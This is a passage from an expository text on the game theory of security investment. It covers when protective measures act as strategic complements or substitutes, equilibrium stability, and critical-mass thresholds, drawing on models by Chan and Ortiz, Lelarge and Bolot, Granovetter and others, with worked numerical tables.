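This mixed equilibrium is a poor forecast because people are very unlikely to stay there. Using it as one would lead to the conclusion that subsidies discourage protection. Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, proved that in games with strictly increasing differences, any equilibrium in which at least two players randomise is unstable under a wide range of learning processes. They assume that players make a best reply to their current beliefs without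 trying to influence the future. They also assume that a player who sees others do at least as much as it had thought possible does not then lower its expectations.

The ten-agent game shows how the proof works. In this game, a small error in beliefs causes a response larger than the error. Suppose everyone believes that the others buy with a probability of 65% instead of 61%. The gain from protection is then 72.6, which is more than 70, so all ten buy. Each sees nine others with protection, more than it expected, so its belief rises further and does not return to 61%. If the belief had instead slipped to 58%, the gain would have been 68.0, nobody would have bought, and the belief would have kept falling.

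A standard defence of mixed equilibria is that agents only appear to randomise, because outsiders can't see the slight differences in their private costs. Those with low costs buy and those with high costs don't. Echenique and Edlin found that these equilibria are also unstable, as long as the disturbance to beliefs is large enough compared with the differences in private costs.

The middle equilibrium can last when agents' private costs differ a great deal, but among similar agents it is better seen as a dividing line between the two extremes. Suppose that costs are spread evenly over a range, with 61% of them below 70. If agents expect one percentage point more adoption, the gain from protection rises by about 0.65. When the range is 20 wide, that rise persuades another 3.3% of agents to adopt, and expectations move further from the equilibrium. When the range is wider than about 65, it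 persuades fewer than 1%, and expectations return to the equilibrium.

### What the theorems leave open

None of these results proves that a trap exists. The ten-agent game is supermodular at any price, but its lowest and highest equilibria differ only at prices between 38.7 and 100, a range set by the risks and the loss. At 30 everybody buys, and at 110 nobody does. A claim that a population faces a coordination problem therefore requires showing that full adoption and no adoption are both equilibria. Heal and Kunreuther start from this assumption in their analysis of tipping sets, the groups whose adoption brings in everyone else.

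A single equilibrium can still be bad for every agent. At a price of 110, the ten agents face a social dilemma in which no one buys and each expects to lose 651, although each would pay 110 if all bought. The game satisfies increasing differences at this price, just as it does in the coordination problem.

The theorems also do not determine the threshold. An agent needs six others because of the particular gains in the table, and a different table with the same two extremes could put the number anywhere from one to nine. For some purposes the exact shape of the table matters little. Vives and Vravosinos describe a weaker condition, *single crossing*, which requires only that once buying is worthwhile, it remains worthwhile as others join. The gain could dip between three and four protected agents without changing any result, provided it did not fall back below the price after rising above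 it.

The highest equilibrium also need not be the best one, as the alarms on the ten-house street showed. Milgrom and Roberts prove the same ranking rule for any two equilibria of a supermodular game where one is higher than the other, and extend it to populations where others' higher actions help some people and hurt the rest. The highest equilibrium is then best for the people who are helped and worst for those who are hurt. They mention the spread of a new technology, which benefits only the people whom the old technology served badly.

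The analyst has some choice over which actions count as "higher." Vives and Vravosinos describe reversing the order of one player's options in two-player games with strategic substitutes. For the airlines considering the better scanner at a price of 250, buying can be the first airline's higher action, and not buying can be the second's. Each airline's higher action then makes the other's more attractive, so the game is supermodular and all the theorems apply. The two extreme equilibria are the ones in which a single airline buys, and each airline prefers the one in which the other pays.

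The trick doesn't work for three airlines. Reversing the order for one makes its choice a complement to the other two airlines' choices, but those two choices are still substitutes for each other. For a network of any size, the theory is useful only if a measure has increasing differences when more protection counts as higher for everyone.

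## Which security measures are strategic complements

Whether a measure is a strategic complement depends partly on how much transferred risk it removes, as the comparison of ordinary baggage screening with the better scanner showed. A measure that leaves its owner exposed to other people's negligence is worth more once those people become careful, while one that keeps out the risks they transfer is worth less.

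### How much transferred risk a complement can remove

*Computing Nash Equilibria in Generalized Interdependent Security Games* (Chan and Ortiz, 2014) works out where security measures change from strategic complements to strategic substitutes. It adds a parameter, α, to Kunreuther and Heal's game, which is the share of transferred risk that remains after an agent invests. Ordinary screening has an α of 1 and gives *own-risk-only protection*. A better scanner with an α of 0.25 gives *partial protection*. *Strong protection* has an α of 0 and blocks all transferred risk.

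Write *p* for an agent's direct risk, *L* for its loss, and *r* for the transferred risk it faces given what the others have done. A loss can happen only once, so an unprotected agent suffers it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. A protected agent suffers it with probability α*r*. The gain from protection, before subtracting its price, is therefore

[*p* + (1 − *p*)*r* − α*r*]*L* = [*p* + (1 − *p* − α)*r*]*L*.

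When other agents invest, *r* falls and nothing else in the formula changes. The gain then falls if 1 − *p* − α is positive and rises if it is negative, so protection is a strategic complement exactly when α is greater than 1 − *p*. Chan and Ortiz call agents with α above 1 − *p* followers and those with α below it free riders.

Equivalently, the measure must remove a smaller share of the transferred risk than the agent's direct risk. A higher transferred risk makes the measure more valuable by giving it more risk to remove. But it also makes reducing direct risk less valuable, because the loss is more likely to arrive from elsewhere anyway. The measure is a strategic complement only if the second effect is larger.

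Chan and Ortiz illustrate the game with an apartment block where a sprinkler can put out a small fire that starts in its owner's flat but not a fierce one that spreads from next door. Suppose the direct risk is 1%, unprotected neighbours add a transferred risk of 10%, and a fire costs 100,000.

| Share of neighbours' fires the sprinkler stops | Gain if neighbours have no sprinklers | Gain if neighbours have sprinklers |
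|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5,900 | 1,000 |

With a direct risk of 1%, a security measure is a strategic complement only if it lets through more than 99% of the transferred risk. A sprinkler that stops 2% of the fires from next door is therefore a substitute, as is almost any product that does something about incoming threats. The condition is easier to meet when the direct risk is high. At the airlines' direct risk of 20%, a scanner could stop nearly a fifth of the transferred bombs and still be a complement.

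One network can contain both followers and free riders. Chan and Ortiz simulated their game on a well-known karate club friendship network, giving each member a random α. More members became followers as the average α rose from 0.4 to 0.6 and then 0.8. In the equilibria, almost all the followers invested and the free riders did not. But a member with an α of 0.8 is a follower only if its direct risk exceeds 20%, so the simulation is a poor guide to networks where direct losses are rare.

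### An epidemic on a network

In Chan and Ortiz's game, a loss spreads at most one step, so a fire that reaches the next flat goes no further. Computer viruses keep spreading, and Lelarge and Bolot (2008) model this kind of spread through a population in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*.

Each person has a random number of contacts, λ on average. An unprotected person catches the virus directly with probability *p*. An infected person, however they caught it, passes it to each unprotected contact with probability *q*₀ and to each protected contact with probability *q*₁, where *q*₁ ≤ *q*₀. In the version used here, protection removes the direct risk, so the three kinds of protection differ only in *q*₁. This probability is zero for strong protection, equal to *q*₀ for own-risk-only protection, and in between for partial protection.

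Let *y* be the share of the population that ends up infected. An unprotected person has on average λ*y* infected contacts, and λ*q*₀*y* of them would pass the virus on. In a large network whose links form at random, the chance that none of them does is exp(−λ*q*₀*y*), where exp(−*x*) is the number 2.718 raised to the power −*x*. To stay healthy the person must also avoid direct infection. When a fraction γ of the population has protection, the infection risks without and with it are

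*p*(0, γ) = 1 − (1 − *p*) exp(−λ*q*₀*y*)

*p*(1, γ) = 1 − exp(−λ*q*₁*y*)

and the infection rate is their average:

*y* = (1 − γ) *p*(0, γ) + γ *p*(1, γ).

This is a fixed-point equation, because *y* depends on the two risks and both risks depend on *y*. As long as some people are unprotected, exactly one value of *y* satisfies it. Lelarge and Bolot prove that this value never rises as more people adopt.

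The gain from adopting is *h*(γ) = *p*(0, γ) − *p*(1, γ), the *incentive curve*. Lelarge draws it for a network with ten contacts per person, a direct risk of 1%, and a 50% chance of catching the virus from an infected contact without protection. Solving the equations for these values gives the following gains, in percentage points:

| Share of people with protection | Strong (*q*₁ = 0) | Partial (*q*₁ = 0.1) | Own-risk-only (*q*₁ = 0.5) |
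|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3 | 36.4 | 0.007 |
| 20% | 98.0 | 39.2 | 0.007 |
| 40% | 94.1 | 42.7 | 0.007 |
| 60% | 80.0 | 47.2 | 0.007 |
| 80% | 13.5 | 52.6 | 0.007 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 53.2 | 0.007 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Strong protection is a strategic substitute at every level of adoption. Someone who has it faces no risk, so the gain from buying it equals the risk of going without, which falls as others adopt. At 80% adoption, the epidemic has nearly died out and the gain is 13.5 points, down from 99.3.

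Own-risk-only protection never becomes less valuable as others adopt. Its incentive curve is *p* exp(−λ*q*₀*y*), the direct risk multiplied by the chance of escaping infection from every contact, and a lower infection rate can only raise that chance. In this network, the gain stays flat until the last person adopts, because own-risk-only protection doesn't slow the virus once it is spreading, and in a very large population even a few unprotected people can start an epidemic that reaches 99% of the population. The curve rises more gradually when the virus is less contagious. With two contacts per person instead of ten, and a direct risk of 30%, the gain is 16.0 points when nobody has protection, 18.8 when half the population has it and 30.0 when everyone does.

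Partial protection changes from a complement to a substitute. Its gain rises from 36.4 points to a peak of about 54 at 87% adoption and then drops to 1. Setting the slope of *h* to zero shows that the peak comes when the infection rate is

*y* = ln[(1 − *p*)*q*₀/*q*₁] / [λ(*q*₀ − *q*₁)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. With Lelarge's numbers this is 40%. Partial protection is a complement while more than 40% of the population would catch the virus, and a substitute below that.

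Forty per cent is high for a single virus, but *y* covers everything that could reach a machine while its owner's protection lasts. Even so, people who buy an imperfect product on a fairly healthy network are probably on the falling part of the curve, where subsidizing one group gives the others less reason to buy.

### Why the two models disagree

By Chan and Ortiz's test, the partial protection in the table should never be a complement. When nobody else has protection, it leaves its owner with 63% of the transferred risk, far below the 99% the test requires.

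The test assumes that α stays the same whatever the others do, whereas in the epidemic model it is the protection against each contact that stays the same. Consider a person with ten contacts:

| Infected contacts | Risk without protection | Risk with partial protection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 65.1% | 34.8 points |
| 5 | 96.9% | 41.0% | 55.9 points |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27.1% | 60.4 points |
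| 1 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0 points |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Partial protection blocks four-fifths of the infections a single contact would transmit. Ten infected contacts will usually infect a protected person anyway, because each one is a separate chance for the virus to get through. With three infected contacts, a protected person usually escapes infection, while an unprotected person usually gets infected. With fewer than three, protection helps less because the risk is lower even without it.

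The share of transferred risk that partial protection leaves, α, is 63% when nobody else has adopted, 38% at the peak of the incentive curve, and close to 20% when infection is rare. As more people adopt, the product works better, and up to the peak this raises the incentive to adopt by more than the falling danger lowers it. The right model for a real measure therefore depends on whether its failures come from one source or many. If a flat has one neighbour and a sprinkler either can or can't handle a fire from that side, a fixed α is reasonable. If a computer receives thousands of messages a month, a filter that misses one malicious message in ten can leave its owner with most of the risk until fewer malicious messages arrive.

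### A better product with fewer buyers

Lelarge and Bolot found that improving a security product can reduce the number of people who use it. If infection costs 1,000 and protection costs 350 on the same network as before, the gain from buying the partial product exceeds its price until 98% of people have bought it. Purchases of a perfect product at the same price stop at 76%.

Free riding can explain why a better security product may have fewer users. When the product is weak, a virus can spread even among its users, so many people must use it before the network is reasonably safe. When the product is good, a smaller group of users can contain the virus, and some people who would have bought the weaker product can rely on that group instead.

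In this example, the population is better off with the perfect product, even though fewer people buy it. About 12% of people catch the virus with the partial product, and 8% with the perfect one. A person's expected cost, counting both the purchase price and the risk, falls from 466 to 350. The seller does worse because the better product sells fewer copies at the same price. This adoption pattern reverses at higher prices. At a price of 600, 70% of people buy the perfect product and nobody buys the partial one, because its benefit never exceeds 540.

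Adoption figures are therefore a bad measure of how well a security technology works. They are also a poor sign of complementarity, since nearly everyone here buys the partial product at a price where the incentive to buy falls as adoption rises.

### Weakest links and best shots

Sometimes a group shares a single level of security, which depends on how its members' efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared several ways efforts can combine, and Hal Varian later applied the comparison to computer systems.

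Hirshleifer's best-known case is a low-lying island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall on his own shore. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the island's safety depends on the *weakest link*. The opposite case is *best shot*, where the strongest effort protects everyone. *Total effort* is between the two, with safety depending on the sum of everyone's efforts.

Pal and Hui (2011), in *Modeling Internet Security Investments*, give computing examples of weakest-link, best-shot and total-effort security. Password security within an organisation is a weakest-link problem because one person's weak password can let an attacker into the whole system. A censorship-resistant network is a best-shot case because a document remains available as long as one computer holding it survives. A file-sharing network is a total-effort case because an attacker who wants to slow it down has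 to contend with the combined effort of its members.

The table shows what a fifth person adds by investing, if full security is worth 1,000 to that person. In the first total-effort column, each investor halves the remaining risk, and in the second, each investor adds more than the one before.

| Others who invest | Weakest link | Total effort, diminishing returns | Total effort, increasing returns | Best shot |
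|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 250 | 120 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 125 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 63 | 280 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 31 | 360 | 0 |

Weakest-link investments are extreme complements, because nobody gains anything until everybody else has invested. Best-shot investments are equally extreme substitutes. Total-effort investments are complements if each addition to the sum is worth more than the one before, and substitutes if it is worth less. If every addition is worth the same, other people's efforts don't affect anyone's decision.

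The usual assumption is diminishing returns, which Varian's analysis shows can lead to strong free riding. If costs are proportional to effort, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work, because that person raises security past the point where anyone else's contribution would be worth the cost.

Lelarge's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2012) apply the two extreme cases, weakest-link and best-shot, to a network where people know how many contacts they have but not whether those contacts have invested. Suppose someone has four contacts, each of whom invests with probability γ. In the weakest-link case, investing is useful only if all four have invested, which has probability γ⁴, or 6% when γ is 0.5 and 66% when γ is 0.9. In the best-shot case, investing is useful only if none of them has, and the probability of this falls from 6% to 0.01% as γ rises from 0.5 to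 0.9. Lelarge calls the first a coordination problem and the second a free-rider problem.

Protection that covers only an agent's own risk is a milder form of the weakest-link problem. In the ten-agent game from the previous section, each unprotected agent reduced the value of everyone else's protection by a tenth. If a loss always spread, instead of one time in ten, a single unprotected agent would reduce that value to zero.

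*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) includes a two-player game close to best shot, in which each player chooses the probability that its own measure works, and one working measure protects both. Suppose protection is worth 500 to each player, and a measure that works with probability *x* costs 500*x*². In equilibrium, both choose one third and each is left with 222. If each instead assumes that the other will do nothing, both choose one half and each is left with 250, because this mistaken pessimism cancels out the free riding. With complements, the same pessimism would discourage investment.

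Security measures that depend on one another create a coordination problem only when they have several owners. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) analyses a single defender who must hold every point of a system against an attacker who needs to break only one. The defender's measures depend on one another as the stretches of sea wall do, but one owner can decide to strengthen them all.

### Attackers who choose their targets

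In the models above, trouble starts at a random point. Hackers and thieves instead look for easy targets, which can turn security measures from substitutes into complements, as happened with the burglar and the visible alarms.

*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) compares the two situations on networks of any shape. Each agent invests to raise its probability of being immune, and immunity protects against both direct and transmitted infection. If the attack hits an agent at random, the benefit of one more point of immunity is the chance that the infection reaches the agent who invests. Other agents' investments lower this chance, so investments are substitutes. The effect is strongest behind a *gatekeeper*, an agent through whom any infection must pass to get from one part of the network to another. The more the gatekeeper invests, the less the agents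 behind it need to invest.

If the attacker observes everyone's security before picking a target, each agent's investment also makes the others more attractive targets, which gives them a reason to invest more. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the game then has elements of complementarity and that agents may spend too much on security. Even when attacks are random, agents do not necessarily spend too little. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013), an earlier version of the work, establishes underinvestment only for networks that are symmetric or locally tree-like, and only if the cost of security rises steeply enough.

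Researchers often call the competition to avoid attack an arms race, but an arms race is not always a game of complements. Bachrach, Draief and Goyal (2016), in *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains*, study two defenders and an attacker who hits the less protected one. Suppose each defender has property worth 1,000, and an attack doesn't spread. In their model, a defender who spends 200 survives an attack with probability 1/6, and one who spends 800 survives with probability 4/9. Here is what a defender has left on average:

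| Rival spends | Defender spends 200 | Defender spends 800 | Gain from the higher spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 200 | −600 |
| 500 | −33 | 200 | 233 |
| 900 | −33 | −356 | −322 |

Spending the extra 600 is worthwhile only when it moves the defender from below the rival to above it. Against a rival who spends 900, the defender is attacked either way and does better not to compete. The gain from the extra spending therefore rises and then falls as the rival spends more, so the game is not supermodular, and it has no equilibrium in which the defenders choose fixed amounts. In equilibrium they randomise, each spending 667 on average, and security spending and the remaining losses together equal the full value of the property. If neither spent anything, the attacker would destroy one property and each defender would keep 500 on average. Bachrach and colleagues therefore recommend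 taxing security, whereas models with random attacks imply that it should be subsidised. They also find that defenders spend less when an attack is more contagious, which makes sense because diverting the attacker to a neighbour is less useful when the damage can spread back.

*Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) focuses on that last effect. In its model, each agent owns one confidential document, and copies spread along the links of a network. An attacker tries to break into one agent's system and, if the attack succeeds, takes every document stored there. An agent's security makes a break-in less likely to succeed, but it can't protect the copies of its own document that other agents hold.

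The outcome depends on how many documents each agent ends up holding. The percentages in the table are the chance that an agent's security defeats an attack. They come from applying the paper's formulas to five agents in symmetric positions, using the cost settings from its numerical examples.

| Documents each agent holds, on average | Best for the group | Equilibrium, random attack | Equilibrium, attacker chooses |
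|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 56% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 64% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

When attacks are random, agents underinvest in security if they share any documents, and they never overinvest. When an attacker chooses its target, agents overinvest if they share little and underinvest if they share a lot, because diverting the attacker to a neighbor doesn't protect a document that everyone has a copy of. This change from overinvestment to underinvestment happens at a lower rate of sharing in densely connected networks, where the potential losses are also largest.

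In their introduction, de Witte and colleagues associate complements with free riding and substitutes with the arms race, which reverses the usual meaning. Their calculations show that when the attacker chooses its target, each agent gains more from investing as the others invest more, so the investments are complements in the sense used here. When attacks are random, the others' choices don't affect an agent's gain from investing.

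Complementarity creates no trap in this model because agents respond too weakly to one another. If each agent holds two documents and the other four all raise their security by ten percentage points, an agent's best reply rises by only about five. Each round of responses is smaller than the last, and the game has a single equilibrium. A trap requires that, over some range, an agent's best reply rise by more than the increase in the others' security.

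Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012), in *Interdependent Defense Games*, add a deliberate attacker to the game with α. The attacker can strike at most one site, and again every equilibrium involves randomising. When protection does nothing against transferred risk, a site that invests at all does so with a higher probability the more damage it could pass on to its neighbours. Sites in the model ignore harm to their neighbours, but the attacker prefers sites from which damage spreads, so those sites have to defend themselves.

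Although De Witte and colleagues cite these games as showing that over-investment prevails in sparse networks, Chan and colleagues' simulations also found equilibria where nobody invested. These occurred on a map of 27,106 networks that make up the Internet, with protection that blocked nearly all transferred risk and cost a thousandth of the possible loss. The attacker had only one strike and could aim it at so many networks that none faced enough risk to justify even that cost.

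Recent models treat more of the participants as strategic. In *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (2025), agents choose their links as well as their protection, and the resulting networks are highly robust against several types of attacker. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) studies two competing platforms, with users and attackers both choosing between them. The platforms' defences are complements, so when one improves its security, the other does too. Stronger defence also attracts users, and a larger user base lets hackers operate on a larger scale, so a platform can draw more attacks by protecting itself better.

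*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes defenders who spend too much on protecting their own systems, because each wants the attacker to go elsewhere, and too little on combining their warning signs with those of other organisations. No single defender can detect attacks across all the organisations, and each one's contribution benefits the rest. The paper concludes that a planner would move money from protecting individual systems to combining warning signs.

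## Critical mass in a large population

In the ten-agent game, an agent bought protection once six of the others had it. In a city or on the Internet, no single purchase noticeably changes anyone else's risk, and people respond to the share of the population that has protection, so the critical mass is also a share. To find it, Lelarge borrowed a method that economists had developed for products such as fax machines.

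### Expectations that come true

People usually must decide whether to buy protection before they know what everyone else will do. If they all expect 30% of the population to buy and only 10% do, they will revise their guess. A *fulfilled-expectations equilibrium* is a level of adoption that comes about when everybody expects it. Lelarge (2011), in *Network Security*, credits the economists Katz and Shapiro with introducing the idea in 1985.

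People need less information in this equilibrium than in the earlier games. Each person needs to know roughly how many people have protection and how infection spreads, but not every other person's risks and costs. Lelarge adds that complete information would be an odd assumption in security, because people would have to publish their defences where attackers could see them.

Suppose the partial protection from the previous section is available on the same network, with ten contacts per person, and everyone stands to lose 1,000. The gain from protection is 364 when no one has it, peaks at 536 when 87% of people have it, and falls to 10 when everyone has it.

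At the price of 350 used earlier, protection was worthwhile even for the first buyer. At a price of 450 it is not, and the gain matches the price at two levels of adoption:

| Share with protection | Share infected | Gain from protection | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 364 | 993 |
| 51% | 75% | 450 | 976 |
| 96% | 20% | 450 | 628 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 450 |

The first three rows are equilibria. At 51% and 96%, buying and not buying are equally good, so nobody gains by switching. At 0%, protection is worth less than it costs. Full adoption would be cheapest for the population, but it is not an equilibrium because each person would be paying 450 for protection worth 10.

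Suppose a few people at a time reconsider, perhaps when their subscriptions run out. If adoption slips from 51% to 50%, the gain drops to 448 and the people reconsidering do not renew. The gain then keeps falling, and adoption shrinks to zero. If adoption instead rises to 52%, the gain is about 453, and people keep buying until 96% have protection. The equilibrium at 51% is therefore unstable, and 51% is the critical mass at this price.

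The equilibrium at 96% is stable because the gain from protection falls there as adoption rises. A few extra buyers push the gain below the price and a few departures push it above, so adoption returns to 96%. Zero adoption is also stable, because the first 1% of buyers raise the gain only from 364 to 365, which is still below the price, and they will drop protection when they next reconsider.

Gradual adjustment matters for the upper equilibrium. If everyone reconsidered on the same day and expected 52% adoption, they would all buy. The gain would then fall to 10, and they would all stop the next time they reconsidered.

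The critical mass rises steeply with the price, from 25% at 400 to 51% at 450 and 70% at 500. Below 364, people buy even if no one else does, and above 536 no level of adoption can sustain itself. Lelarge and Bolot describe a population between these two prices as trapped without protection, although widespread adoption would last if it were reached.

### When people stand to lose different amounts

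A bank loses more from a virus than a household does, so it has more reason to buy protection. To include such differences, let *F*(ℓ) be the share of people who stand to lose ℓ or less, and let *c* be the price. Lelarge finds the equilibria as follows:

1. Someone who expects a share γᵉ of the population to have protection buys it if ℓ*h*(γᵉ) is greater than *c*, which means that ℓ is greater than *c*/*h*(γᵉ).
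2. The share of people with losses that large is 1 − *F*(*c*/*h*(γᵉ)).
3. In equilibrium this share equals the expected one. Writing γ for both gives γ = 1 − *F*(*c*/*h*(γ)).
4. Solving for the price gives *c* = *h*(γ)*F*⁻¹(1 − γ).

The right-hand side of the last equation is the demand curve *w*(γ). *F*⁻¹ is the inverse of *F*, so a share γ of the population has losses above *F*⁻¹(1 − γ). If people with the largest losses buy first, *F*⁻¹(1 − γ) is the last buyer's loss, and *w*(γ) is the most that buyer would pay.

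An ordinary demand curve slopes down because each new buyer values the product less than the one before. *F*⁻¹(1 − γ) falls for the same reason, but *h*(γ) may be rising. If the rise in *h* outweighs this fall at low adoption but not at high adoption, *w* has a hump. A price between the curve's starting point and its peak then meets the curve twice. At the left crossing, a little extra adoption raises the last buyer's valuation above the price and draws in more buyers, while at the right crossing it pushes the valuation below the price.

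The table shows three populations with the same partial protection. Everyone in the first stands to lose 1,000. Losses are spread evenly between 700 and 1,000 in the second, and between 0 and 1,000 in the third. Each entry is the price that the last buyer would pay.

| Share with protection | All lose 1,000 | Losses from 700 to 1,000 | Losses from 0 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 364 | 364 | 364 |
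| 20% | 392 | 368 | 313 |
| 40% | 427 | 376 | 256 |
| 60% | 472 | 387 | 189 |
| 80% | 526 | 400 | 105 |
| 90% | 532 | 388 | 53 |
| 100% | 10 | 7 | 0 |

When losses are identical, the population can be trapped at any price between 364 and 536. When losses vary from 700 to 1,000, that range shrinks to 364 to about 400. At a price of 380, for example, the equilibria have 0%, 49% and 92% of the population investing. When losses vary from 0 to 1,000, the curve only falls, so each price has one equilibrium and there is no critical mass.

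Lelarge's Theorem 4 gives general conditions for a critical mass. It assumes that losses run from zero to a maximum, which Lelarge sets to 1, with some people at every level, and that *w* has a single peak. The gain *h* must be rising when adoption is close to zero. Any one of these is then enough:

- Protection is worth nothing to anyone when nobody else has it.
- The gain rises steeply as the first few people adopt.
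- Many people are close to the maximum loss, so the second buyer values protection almost as much as the first.

These conditions all come from the slope of *w* at zero adoption. As the first few people buy, the gain rises at the rate *h*′(0), while the last buyer's loss falls at the rate 1/*F*′(1), where *F*′(1) is the density of people at the top of the scale. The curve rises at first if *h*′(0) exceeds *h*(0)/*F*′(1). In the example, this requires a density above 2.9. An even spread over the whole scale has a density of 1, which is too low, but an even spread over the top 30% has a density of 3.3, which is high enough.

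Lelarge concludes that incentives that rise with adoption typically lead to a coordination problem. The table suggests a narrower conclusion, because the same incentive curve produces a trap in only two of the three populations. Losses from a computer virus probably vary by much more than 30%, so models with identical agents are likely to overestimate how often partial protection creates a trap.

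### The comparison with fax machines

Economides and Himmelberg derived the same kind of curve for fax machines in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (1994). In their model, a consumer with income *y* would pay up to *y*(*k* + *dn*^α) for a machine when a share *n* of the market has one. The constant *k* sets the machine's value when nobody else has one, while *d* and α determine how much each new owner adds. For a pure communication device, *k* is zero because the first owner has nobody to communicate with.

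Lelarge adapted their three conditions for a critical mass. They illustrate the first with telephones, the second with specialised software whose users help one another, and the third with a popular word processor.

In this model, people without a fax machine are unaffected when others buy one. The gain from buying a machine therefore equals the value of owning it, which rises until the last consumer buys. The demand curve turns down only because the remaining consumers have lower incomes. If everyone had the same income, universal ownership would be an equilibrium at any price up to the value of a machine in a full network.

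With security, the curve also turns down because *h* itself falls near full adoption. This is why adoption in the population with identical losses stops at 96% when the price is 450.

Economides and Himmelberg define "critical mass" differently, as the smallest network that can exist in equilibrium at any price, which is the level of adoption at the peak of the curve. In the example with identical losses, that level is 87%, whereas the unstable equilibrium at a price of 450 is 51%. The two definitions agree only at the highest price that can support any adoption.

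They also assume that consumers always reach the largest network a given price can support. Adoption would then jump from zero to 87% when the price of protection fell to 536. If people instead waited until buying was worthwhile on its own, adoption would stay at zero until the price fell to 364, then jump to 98%. The demand curve does not show which will happen.

The American fax market grew abruptly. In the early 1980s machines sold for more than $2,000 on average, and in 1983 fewer than a million were in use. Average prices fell to about $500 by 1985 and $250 by 1987. Demand more than doubled in 1987 and again in 1988, and by 1991 there were more than 10 million machines.

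Falling prices alone would have increased sales, so Economides and Himmelberg calculated how fast the fax market would have grown, given prices and incomes, if the number of other users had not mattered. They attributed the remaining growth to the network effect. The accuracy of this estimate therefore depends on whether they accounted for everything else that made fax machines more attractive. It is evidence that the network effect sped up growth, but it does not show that the market had been stuck below a threshold.

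### Hockey helmets and riots

The idea of a threshold is older than the fax model. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) began with a hockey player who told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the other players didn't. He thought that if the league required helmets, they would all wear them and nobody would mind.

Schelling plotted the payoff from each of two choices against the number of people making the choice that benefits others. If that choice has the lower payoff when few people make it and the higher payoff when many do, the two curves cross and there are two equilibria, one where nobody makes it and one where everyone does. To move from the first equilibrium to the second, which is better, enough people have to switch to get past the crossing.

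His diagrams also show that a group can gain by acting together before it is large enough to bring in everyone else. In the example with identical losses and a price of 450, a protected person's total cost falls below 993, the cost when nobody buys, once 45% of people have protection. Each member would still do better by dropping out, so the group needs some way of keeping its members. Once it passes 51%, buying is worthwhile for everyone.

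Schelling also found that population size can determine whether a situation is a coordination problem or a social dilemma. If payoffs depend on the number of people who join rather than their share, a small population may not have enough people to reach the point where joining becomes better than staying out. Staying out is then the best choice whatever the others do, but adding people could create a second equilibrium in which everyone joins.

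*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes how adoption develops over time when people have different thresholds. A person's threshold is the share of others who must act before that person will. The share acting in the next period is the share whose thresholds are at or below the share acting now, and adoption stops changing when the two shares are equal.

Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people. One person will riot even if nobody else does, another will join if one person is rioting, a third if two are, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person instead joins only when two others are rioting, the riot ends with a single rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, and he concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does.

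A more realistic spread of thresholds can also produce a sudden jump in participation. Granovetter modeled the crowd's thresholds as a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people rioted when the standard deviation was just below 12.2, and almost everyone did when it was just above.

In the security model, a person's threshold is the lowest level of adoption at which protection is worth its price. Among people with losses from 700 to 1,000 facing a price of 380, those with the most to lose have a threshold of 12%. Nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody adopts first. Some adopters would also drop out later, because partial protection loses value once adoption passes 87%. Granovetter's basic riot model does not allow for people dropping out.

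Simon Fraser University's *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* points out that Schelling looked for all the equilibria, whereas Granovetter asked which one a group reaches if it starts from zero. Granovetter's question is the relevant one for a new security product, which starts with no users.

His results may exaggerate how much depends on a single person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make a group's outcome less sensitive to its members' exact thresholds, and therefore easier to predict. In the second crowd, for instance, a bystander who joined on impulse could fill the gap left by the missing person.

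### A good equilibrium that needs almost everybody

The incentive to invest in own-risk-only protection never falls as more people invest, but on a highly contagious network the critical mass is almost the entire population.

On the ten-contact network, keeping this protection is worth 10 if everyone has it, but only 0.07 if any fixed share of a very large population lacks it, because an epidemic then reaches almost everyone anyway.

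At any price between 0.07 and 10, it is therefore an equilibrium for nobody to buy and also for everybody to buy. Lelarge and Bolot prove in *Network Externalities and the Deployment of Security Features and Protocols* that this kind of protection always has a lower and an upper price limit between which both equilibria are possible.

In a population of a million, the better equilibrium is fragile. If 70 people go without protection, there is about an even chance that at least one of them catches the virus directly and starts an epidemic. This cuts the value of everyone else's protection from 10 to about 5. If 500 people, or 0.05% of the population, go without, the value falls to about 0.14. At a price of 5, the critical mass is therefore everyone except about 70 people.

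The good equilibrium also requires protection that never fails. If protection cuts the direct risk from 1% to 0.1% instead of to zero, the virus gets started even when everybody has protection, and still reaches 99% of them. Under Lelarge and Bolot's formulas, both price limits are then about 0.06, so the range with two equilibria practically disappears and nobody buys protection at a price of 5.

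Protection is easier to sustain in a less contagious network. With two contacts per person instead of ten and a direct risk of 30%, protection at a price of 200 has a critical mass of 64%. If 1% of people then let their protection lapse, it is still worth 278 to everyone else, which is more than the price.

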